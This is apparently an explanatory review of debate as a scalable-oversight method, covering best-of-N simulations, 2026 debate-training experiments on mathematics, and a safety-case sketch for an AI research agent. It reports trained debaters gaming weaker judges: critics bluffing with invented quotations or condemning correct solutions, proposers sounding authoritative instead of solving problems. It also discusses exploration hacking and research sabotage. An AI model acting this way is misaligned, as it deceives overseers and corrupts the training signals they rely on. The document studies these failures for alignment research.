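The formula implies that best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. A trick the model uses once in a million answers appears at most ten times in a million with best-of-10. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In its standard form, it maximises the reward r minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>. With β at 0.05, the factor for an answer that scores 1 is about 485 million times the factor for an answer that scores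 0. Real training may never find the higher-scoring answer, but the method doesn't rule it out.

Even behaviour within reach of sampling may not show up in a small sample. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a made-up case with five possible answers. The scores track true quality for the three common answers, but the two rarest, with probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, get the highest scores despite being poor. The formula gives these results for Wahi's numbers:

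| Samples | Chance of returning the rarest, highest-scoring answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 |

A researcher who stopped at eight or ten samples would see quality more than double and might conclude that the judge was safe to optimise against.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment compared three protocols. In the first, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. The second adds a critique, and the third adds the proposer's rebuttal. The prompts forbid either debater to concede, so the critic must always attack the solution and the proposer must always defend it.

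For each question, the debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These form a tree with 50,000 complete debates. The judge answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The selection runs backwards from the end of the debate. In the version with critiques only, it has three steps:

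1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and use the best-of-m formula to give the more damaging ones more weight.
2. Average the judge's scores with these weights, which gives the solution's value against a critic of that strength.
3. Rank the solutions by value and apply best-of-n to them. Proposer accuracy is the chance that the selected solution is correct.

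If the debate includes rebuttals, the same procedure starts one level deeper, at the rebuttals, where the proposer favours those that raise the score. Best-of-1 involves no selection, so every critique or rebuttal counts equally.

In a pool of N solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), best-of-n selection picks the solution with rank k with probability (k/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((k − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>. With 50 solutions and best-of-10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 65% chance. The researchers can calculate this for any n and m without generating anything new, so they can strengthen one debater without changing the other. Earlier studies used cruder selection. Khan and colleagues, for example, scored each argument against a placeholder opponent.

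A small tree with two solutions and two critiques of each shows the effect of best-of-n sampling. Suppose the judge rates the right solution 0.7 and the wrong one 0.8 without a critique. After reading a critique, it rates the right solution 0.7 or 0.5 and the wrong one 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the critique. A best-of-2 critic picks the more damaging critique with probability 3/4, so the wrong solution's expected rating is 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.30.

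| Protocol | Value of right solution | Value of wrong solution | Proposer accuracy with best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.70 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Critic without selection | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.55 | 0.30 | 75% |

Without selection, the proposer would be right 50% of the time. Selecting by the judge's score alone, with no critic, lowers accuracy to 25%, even though the proposer's expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.775. Adding an ordinary critic reverses the ranking of the two solutions and raises accuracy to 75%. The stronger critic lowers both solutions' scores but doesn't change their ranking, so accuracy stays at 75%.

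A stronger critic matters when only some critiques find the flaw. If the wrong solution scored 0.9 after one critique and 0.4 after the other, its average would be 0.65, higher than the right solution's 0.60. Against a best-of-2 critic, its expected score would fall to 0.525, just below the right solution's 0.55.

### What the selection did to accuracy

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the debates in the main experiments, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, judged them. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs). To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts. Each question took about 52,500 debater calls, which cost about $500, and judging added about $3.

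When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, it won more often on the programming problems but was right less often, as in the first row of the small example. On the grid puzzles its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, so this judge was good enough to optimise against on that task.

Adding an ordinary critic generally made the proposer more accurate than selecting against the judge alone did. On the programming problems and the Lean proofs, the critic counteracted judge hacking by lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Letting the proposer rebut the critic helped further on programming and grid puzzles. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy while raising the win rate, so the proposer's defence was misleading the judge. This may be because Lean disputes often depend on facts the proposer can assert but the judge can't look up, such as whether a library contains a certain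 lemma.

To check whether the extra rounds helped only because they added text, the researchers also gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate, with no critic. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Selecting the strongest critiques or rebuttals barely changed average accuracy on any of the three tasks. This held across three judges and on 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved only sometimes. The researchers call this a null result on self-play, since most of the benefit of debate came from facing a fixed, prompted critic.

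### Why a stronger critic added so little

The average combines questions with different results. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting stronger critiques did raise accuracy, because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. In one problem, a walker moves at random over a tree with several arms of equal length, and the program must calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the example in the problem statement.

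For two arms of length one, this formula gives 6. The calculation in a weak critique also gave 6, but the critique described the match as accidental. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The calculation in a stronger critique gave 4, which was presented as proof that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end, one step back and three more on average to reach the other end. So the strong critique included an input that does break the program, but its own answer for that input was wrong. The judge seems to have responded to a confident counterexample without checking it. Selecting for such critiques helps when the program is wrong, but a critic could just as easily use an invented counterexample against a correct program.

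On another problem, critic selection lowered accuracy. Even the strongest published critique of a wrong program included only inputs that the program handled correctly, followed by an assertion that a failing input must exist. Picking the most convincing critique can't reveal a program's flaw if none of the critiques identifies it.

The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Stronger selection should increase the effect, but it also makes the estimates noisier because it puts more weight on a few critiques. Arcadia Alignment accepts that the results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Harder questions, or much stronger selection of the proposer's solutions, might reveal a benefit.

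Averaging extra critiques gives a steadier estimate of each solution's quality, and searching through them finds the most damaging one. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on the study, averaging had a large effect, while searching had little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The "ordinary critic" in the main results was an average over 50 critiques, so part of its benefit may come from collecting many opinions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer, however, each solution received only one critique.

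### How good a substitute for training is it?

An obvious objection to best-of-N is that it uses about as many samples as one step of reinforcement learning, while real training takes many steps. The researchers reply that a training step changes the model's weights only slightly, whereas selection shows directly which outputs earn high reward. In their experiments, selection moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points, far more than one training step would. Selecting from ten samples was also enough to lower accuracy on some tasks, so the pressure was strong enough to expose judge hacking.

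They also cite earlier research by Gao and colleagues, which found that accuracy and win rate follow a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning goes further along it. If so, the curve's direction is more informative than the accuracy it reaches. But that research involved no opponent, and the researchers concede that the comparison is less straightforward with two players. Wahi's example is another reason for caution, because its curve is rising at eight samples but starts to fall soon after.

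Arcadia Alignment describes success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. It is clearly not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong. The critics in the programming debates were at the limit of their ability to calculate counterexamples. Training might extend that ability, so it could help a critic even if best-of-N did not.

Some of the limits come from the cost of the tree. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls, so 20 replies to every rebuttal would mean a million more calls per question. The debaters were run without hidden reasoning to save money, so the judge saw critics search for flaws. Critics sometimes raised several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The study also didn't test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

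The judges gave one-word answers because the ranking needs finely graded scores. If a judge that reasoned before answering gave five verdicts on each solution, many solutions would tie at five out of five. The researchers tried a reasoning judge on the programming problems, with eight verdicts per debate. This judge made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic, but otherwise changed little.

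The most serious limit is that best-of-N handles each question separately, so nothing learned on one carries over to the next. In training, a trick that works on many questions is rewarded on all of them, so the model learns to use it more often. Kenton and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they trained on a fifth of their mathematics problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes across problems while each problem needs its own mathematics.

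Their preliminary training runs are also evidence against the idea that a frozen critic is enough. Proposers trained against a frozen critic did no better than proposers trained with no critic, and sometimes did worse. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a proposer trained against the same critic for thousands of steps has time to learn what that critic misses, which it can't do when it only generates ten samples per question.

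## Debaters trained to win

Most simulated debates leave out the training that the debate proposal depends on. In 2026 two groups trained language models to debate mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge. In both experiments, a proposer trained with a critic became more accurate than one trained against the judge alone. But in one experiment the critic learned to talk the judge out of correct answers, while in the other it helped the judge stay reliable as long as the criticism was short.

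### Training for an assigned side

In earlier training experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. Radhakrishnan's work with Claude 2 found no clear benefit to the judge from more persuasive debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), did find a benefit, using stories hidden from the judge and a much smaller debater, Llama 3 8B. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debate studies.

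At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. Training made it more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, while the version it was trained from won 31%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but its training did not make the judge more accurate.

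There was little sign that the debaters' replies to each other mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's case. The clearest change after training was that the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, so the judge may have gained mainly from seeing more of the hidden text. Because the debaters couldn't choose their answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

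### Two experiments with mathematics

The two experiments of 2026 let the proposer choose its answer. Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues ran one, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the other. Both groups trained a single model to play both proposer and critic, and left the judge unchanged. The critic gained whatever reward the proposer lost.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
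|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | the harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems | a private set similar to the AIME, an American competition |
| Order of speeches | solution and critique, in some runs followed by a rebuttal and a last word from the critic | solution and critique, in some runs followed by a rebuttal |
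| Length | 768 tokens (under 600 words) per speech, with the same limit on private reasoning | critiques of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, after longer private reasoning |
| Main measures | proposer accuracy and the share of correct verdicts | proposer accuracy and a correlation between verdicts and the truth |

Each group compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the baseline, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge assessed it without a critic. In the other, the proposer earned reward for matching the answer key, which should be about as good as training with a perfect judge. In debate and the baseline, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

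### A critic that defeats the judge

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate on new problems in every run. With the Llama judge, debate training ended up between the baseline and training on the answer key. With the Qwen3-30B judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

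Meanwhile the Llama judge's share of correct verdicts in the debates with four speeches fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it approved of the solution at first and attacked it only in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

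The proposer kept improving under such a judge, probably because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct attempt still scores higher on average than a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. This advantage disappears only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

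This won't hold for every kind of error. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show mathematically that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. They also describe cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debates, which reward the critic only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But they don't know whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or just lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

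The accuracy gain over the baseline is tentative because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. They estimate that 100 training steps cost about $250, so more runs would be affordable.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol with different incentives, is not easy to train at small scale. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, and neither role clearly learned anything. This result is better evidence about small models and short training than about the protocol.

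### A critic that keeps the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues started with a judge that could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at first. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share that accepted it. If six did, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add text aimed at influencing the judge instead of solving the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

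To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. If the proposer then learns to write more convincingly without getting more solutions right, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 80% to 94%, but the MCC falls to 0.34.

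In the actual runs, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the height of the peak. They are probably right, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't know to stop training then.

The peak was also slightly higher. Proposers reached 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when they trained on the answer key. The difference between the last two figures, 4.7 points, is what the baseline loses by relying on a fallible judge. The critic recovered 2.1 of those points:

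(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This is the "45% of the gap" in the study's abstract, not a 45% increase in the proposer's accuracy. The percentage is quite uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. The 77.3% comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 75.9%. If the true value were that low, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. If it were the same distance above 77.3%, debate would have recovered about a third.

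The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects all of them. They did only three training runs without a critic and four with one.

Kenton and colleagues also slowed the proposer's training in the debate runs to keep the game stable. They cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower training would delay judge hacking even if the critic had no effect, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would directly test whether slower training accounts for these results.

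### Word limits and weaker judges

The critic helped only under a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. In the main runs, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward for exceeding the limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

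Even short critiques mixed real objections with emphatic formatting and demands that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues don't think a critic has to be honest, because after training they would keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case regardless of the truth. Their aim is more modest than that of the 2018 proposal, which was for both debaters to end up telling the truth. The researchers report that their critic fell short of the attorney standard too, because much of what it wrote was a superficial attempt to sway the judge.

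A word limit also has a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. This is probably a small problem for competition mathematics, where pointing to one wrong line is often enough to show that a solution fails. It could be a serious problem for a long proof or a large program.

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve a problem itself and had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, the proposer exploited it faster than the normal judge. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more, making the proposer almost as accurate as in the two-speech debates with the normal judge. A rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, presumably because the critique alone had kept it reliable.

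The speeches were less encouraging. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer had a rebuttal, it also used more aggressive persuasion. The judge still reached better verdicts and seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. Before training, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind group used harder problems and more capable models, so its proposer and critic both had something to learn. It also updated all model parameters.

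This account may explain why accuracy rose in all the runs by Wells and colleagues, including those without a critic. A model that can already solve a problem at length may improve quickly just by learning to fit the solution into less space. Because accuracy rose even without a critic, their baseline had no collapse for a critic to prevent.

It explains less convincingly why the critic defeated one judge and not the other. The runs without word limits are better evidence on that question, because the DeepMind critic also took over in those runs, with the same models and without the handicap. Wells and colleagues allowed their critic several times as many words, so the length of the critiques probably explains much of the difference.

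The quality of the judge probably matters too. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the weakened Flash Lite judge also fell for bluffs, even though the critic still had a word limit. Letting the critic speak last may make the problem worse, especially if it can save its attack for a speech that nobody answers, but this can't be the whole explanation because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind debates.

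The two groups therefore agree more than their headline findings suggest. Both saw critics learn to exploit the judge when the rules allowed it. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless developers restrict the players, and Carro and colleagues call preventing it an open challenge. The DeepMind result shows that a fairly crude restriction can prevent it for one judge and one kind of problem.

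### What untrained debates would have missed

Researchers who studied the DeepMind critic without training it might have wrongly concluded that the wording of its prompt made an important difference to the protocol. The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and objects only to errors that change the answer. With this prompt, the critic often conceded at the start of training. Other runs used a prompt that told the critic to make the strongest case against every solution. During training, the reward overrode these instructions, and critics with either prompt ended up behaving the same way, attacking real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbling over the wording of the problem.

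In their inference-only tests, Elasky and colleagues found that judges did about as well without rebuttals, but they declined to conclude that rebuttals would be useless in training. The weakened-judge runs suggest that they were right to be cautious. An untrained critic may bluff too rarely for rebuttals to matter, but once a critic has learned to bluff, the proposer can use a rebuttal to expose it. The models and tasks also differed, though, so this is only one possible reason for the different results.

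The decline after the peak also appears only over time. At the start of training, the DeepMind judge was reasonably good at identifying correct solutions, so a test at that point would have suggested that training on its verdicts was safe, with or without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong final answers and, in some runs, told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Accuracy started much lower, and the proposer sometimes revealed its instructions. But accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. In the runs without a critic, the proposer abandoned the instruction after about 20% of training.

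The study describes this as debate training overriding the misleading prompts. But accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the judge's reward alone seems to have been enough to override them. The critic kept the judge more reliable and the proposer's accuracy higher. When both players had misleading prompts and the judge was weak, the critic never stopped inventing errors, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with that judge.

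Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training. The result is still relevant to inference-only experiments that assign one debater a false answer. Those experiments measure how well a model follows an instruction to deceive, but a trained proposer that can choose its answer may have no reason to follow that instruction.

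Training also shows whether the debaters have stopped improving, as the theory requires. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from each stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer kept getting better against a given critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither made clear progress, and there was no sign of the two returning to old strategies to beat each other's new ones.

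Players that have stopped learning may still be far from their best play. In separate runs, the researchers trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the model could learn to recognise errors without learning to convince the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or rarely changed.

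### One model generation judging the next

The DeepMind judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data. Kenton and colleagues warn that a person overseeing a far more capable AI system might fail in quite different ways. A person might not fall for the tricks that work on Flash Lite, but might fall for others that these debaters had no reason to learn.

Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next, which would make a judge from the same family a realistic choice. They argue that people can't read millions of tokens of an AI agent's work quickly enough to provide the reward. People would instead write the rules of the debate, check samples of the results and revise the protocol.

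That answers the objection about similarity well, but it doesn't settle how large the difference in ability can be. The judge solved about 67% of the problems and the debaters peaked at about 75%, so the gap was small. The weakened-judge runs widened the gap, but they also made the judge worse in absolute terms, so they can't show which change made hacking easier.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these causes using small Qwen models, school mathematics and no critic. The models in training learned to exploit every judge, although all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model being trained. Even the most resistant judge, which had seven billion parameters, came to accept about half of all wrong answers. Judges that were initially better at telling right from wrong tended to be less badly fooled. But in one comparison planned in advance,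 the judge with the larger advantage over its trainee was exploited 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller advantage. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not establish whether the judge's quality or the gap matters more.

How far the DeepMind result carries over to later models depends partly on whether the judge's own quality or the gap between judge and debaters is decisive. If it is the judge's quality, a more capable judge might resist hacking even when the debaters are much stronger, and might allow longer critiques. If it is the gap, improving both models together would not reduce hacking, and a gap larger than eight points could make it worse.

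The mathematics problems also gave the judge an unusually clear question, which was only whether the final answer was correct. This made Kenton and colleagues' measurements possible, but because a flawed solution can end in the right number, the judge might still have to work out the answer for itself after the critic found a flaw. A judge asked to assess the reasoning could stop at the flaw. In tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, plausible but wrong arguments may be harder to reject. For those tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to measure whether the answers improve.

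## What a safety argument would need from these experiments

Researchers can check whether debate training has worked on competition mathematics because the problems come with an answer key. A developer deploying a system on work that nobody can check must argue from other evidence that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what one might look like for a system trained by debate. Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, say that their case is not strong with current techniques. They wrote it partly to find out which evidence is missing, so it is a useful standard for judging what simulated debates can contribute.

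### Four claims about an AI researcher

The sketch imagines an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it a question that would take a person a week or two. The agent works on it for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To argue that it won't, the developer has to defend four claims:

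1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small during deployment because training continues.
4. A system that is wrong that rarely can't cause unacceptable harm.

Most experiments with simulated debates bear on the second claim, but they test simpler protocols than the one in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which researchers have so far tried only with small models that learned little. In code, logic and mathematics, critics have now helped judges who see everything the debaters see, so Buhl and colleagues' 2025 statement that the benefits of debate had not extended to such cases is out of date. But those debates had only a few speeches and did not split a claim into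 subclaims over many levels.

### Whether the debaters have found their best play

The first claim needs a mathematical proof that good debaters can exist without unrealistic amounts of computation. It also needs evidence that training has stopped improving the debaters. Only experiments that train debaters can provide this evidence. Kenton and colleagues came closest in 2026, with debaters that stopped making clear progress well before training ended.

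But debaters can stop improving without having found their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its reward would then level off as if the debater had nothing left to learn.

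One proposed test is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a rough lower limit on how much a model could gain by exploring. Arcadia Alignment has already done this with an untrained proposer. If a trained debater could still gain a lot from this selection, it is not near equilibrium. If it gains nothing, it may be near equilibrium, or it may be keeping its best arguments out of every sample.

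Debates between today's models can't rule out exploration hacking by a later system. But researchers could use them to test methods for detecting it, if they first trained a model to hold back on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap.

### Whether winning means being right

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so for the second claim the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and submits every branch to a simulated human judge. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then show that M is mostly right.

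The proof has to deal with obfuscated arguments, because M would expose the flaw in one but an ordinary debate might miss it. The proof also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the subclaims don't change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this assumption and left the evidence for it blank.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol that can handle less stable arguments if the developer uses more computation. Its guarantees hold even for the worst possible question, but they don't model errors in the human judgment that the protocol consults. If Alice's answer is wrong, a debate catches her with probability ρ<sup>−d</sup>, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the argument's "fractional block sensitivity", roughly the number of separate small groups of subclaims that could each overturn the conclusion. With a ρ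 of 4 and three levels, one debate catches the mistake one time in 64, so a 95% chance of catching it would take about 190 independent debates.

Simulated debates could help by showing how sensitive real arguments are to changes in their subclaims. Researchers could collect arguments that models make about code or experiments, change a few subclaims, and count how often the conclusion fails. This wouldn't require superhuman debaters, though the arguments of later systems might be more sensitive.

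M could also be wrong. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate does not stop a debater from changing what a word means between subclaims. Judges who see only the final subclaims would miss the change. Some true claims, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which experiment is worth running, may have no supporting argument that a person could follow.

The sketch proposes trial debates at this point, to compare people's verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics. Some experiments have already done this kind of test, with people judging debates about scientific claims or about stories hidden from them. But people who judge well in these tests may not judge well when the answer isn't known.

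Experiments with model judges matter because the sketch uses a simulated human judge. The developer must therefore show that people judge well and that the simulation judges as they do. The simulation's accuracy alone doesn't establish the second point. GPT-4o agreed only modestly with people in the COVID-19 debates, which is weak support for replacing human judges with a model, although nobody had trained GPT-4o to predict human verdicts.

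### Average accuracy and the worst case

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Simulated debate experiments usually measure judge accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose one judge has a 20% chance of misjudging any answer, while another is always wrong about the same fifth of the questions and always right about the rest. Both are 80% accurate. Training on the first judge's verdicts still favours the right answer to every question, but training on the second's teaches the wrong answer to a fifth of them.

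Repeating the debate doesn't help with the second judge either. In the sketch, developers use a research paper only if it passes several debates in a row. With five debates, a false paper would get past the first judge about once in 3,000 attempts, but it would get past the second judge every time if it fell within that judge's blind spot.

A capable debater would look for that blind spot. Most experiments don't measure how well it could exploit one, because researchers choose the questions, assign the answers and report an average. Training creates some pressure to find such weaknesses, and through it the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments found the judge's weakness for long arguments. To estimate the worst case, experimenters would need to reward debaters for finding these weaknesses and report the lowest judge accuracy they can cause. Having several people judge each debate would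 also help, because mistakes that most of them share are probably systematic.

*Can we trust the judge* proposes borrowing methods from cognitive science, including signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from a general tendency to accept or reject. If the judge accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the theory measures the ability as

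d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.03. One who accepts 70% and 30% has almost the same d′, 1.05, yet is right 70% of the time on a balanced set of questions, compared with 65% for the first judge. The first judge's main problem is a readiness to agree, which a stricter standard of proof might correct. A low d′ would be harder to fix, because the judge would really be unable to tell the answers apart.

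Juries are another possible remedy, but they can improve the average while making the worst case worse. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where people share a misconception. If they err independently on any given question, majority voting has this effect:

| | Ordinary questions | Questions with a shared misconception | All questions |
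|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Jury of three | 90% | 22% | 83% |
| Very large jury | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | about 90% |

A debater who can steer the debate towards a misconception the jurors share would do better against the jury than against a single judge. Panels of different models might avoid this, but their measured gains are too hard to interpret to show that they do.

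Developers could also change the protocol. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. A dishonest debater might block the questions that would expose it, so the rules would have to limit this power. The UK AI Security Institute discusses such changes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* and expects them to solve only part of the problem. M includes how judges are trained and when they are consulted, so a debate that reproduces M perfectly will reproduce their errors too.

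Buhl and colleagues therefore call for research on how often human judges are right in subjects with known answers, which systematic errors they commonly make, and how to design the judging process to reduce those errors. Researchers can use model judges to prepare such studies, but not to answer these questions about people.

### Staying honest during deployment

To support the third claim, the developers keep training the agent while it is in use. They submit every action to debate and update the model at regular intervals. Simulated debates would be well suited to testing this approach. Researchers could train debaters on one kind of problem, switch to another and count the errors before the next update. But both groups that trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 tested them on problems similar to the training problems.

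*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from established practice, in which engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that AI researchers have often used safety cases to justify a system after developing it. This criticism applies less to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which specifies the training and deployment rules before the system exists. However, the sketch does not yet provide evidence that continued training would keep the error rate low.

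The fourth claim depends more on the setting than on debate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotaging a project takes 30 bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the agent will reach 30 about once in five million runs. But an agent that takes no bad actions in nine runs and 100 in the tenth also averages 1%, and it could sabotage every tenth project.

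Buhl and colleagues allow for part of this danger. They assume that each error does as much harm as possible, ask for a probability distribution over the error rate, and have the datacentre reset to stop errors accumulating across runs. They also admit that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. A study of simulated debates that reports only average accuracy does not show how errors cluster.

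Even an average error rate is hard to establish when it has to be very low. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Google DeepMind's debate-trained proposers fell far short of that, though they worked on deliberately hard problems.

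*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single model judge at detecting sabotaged research.

### Extrapolating to larger gaps

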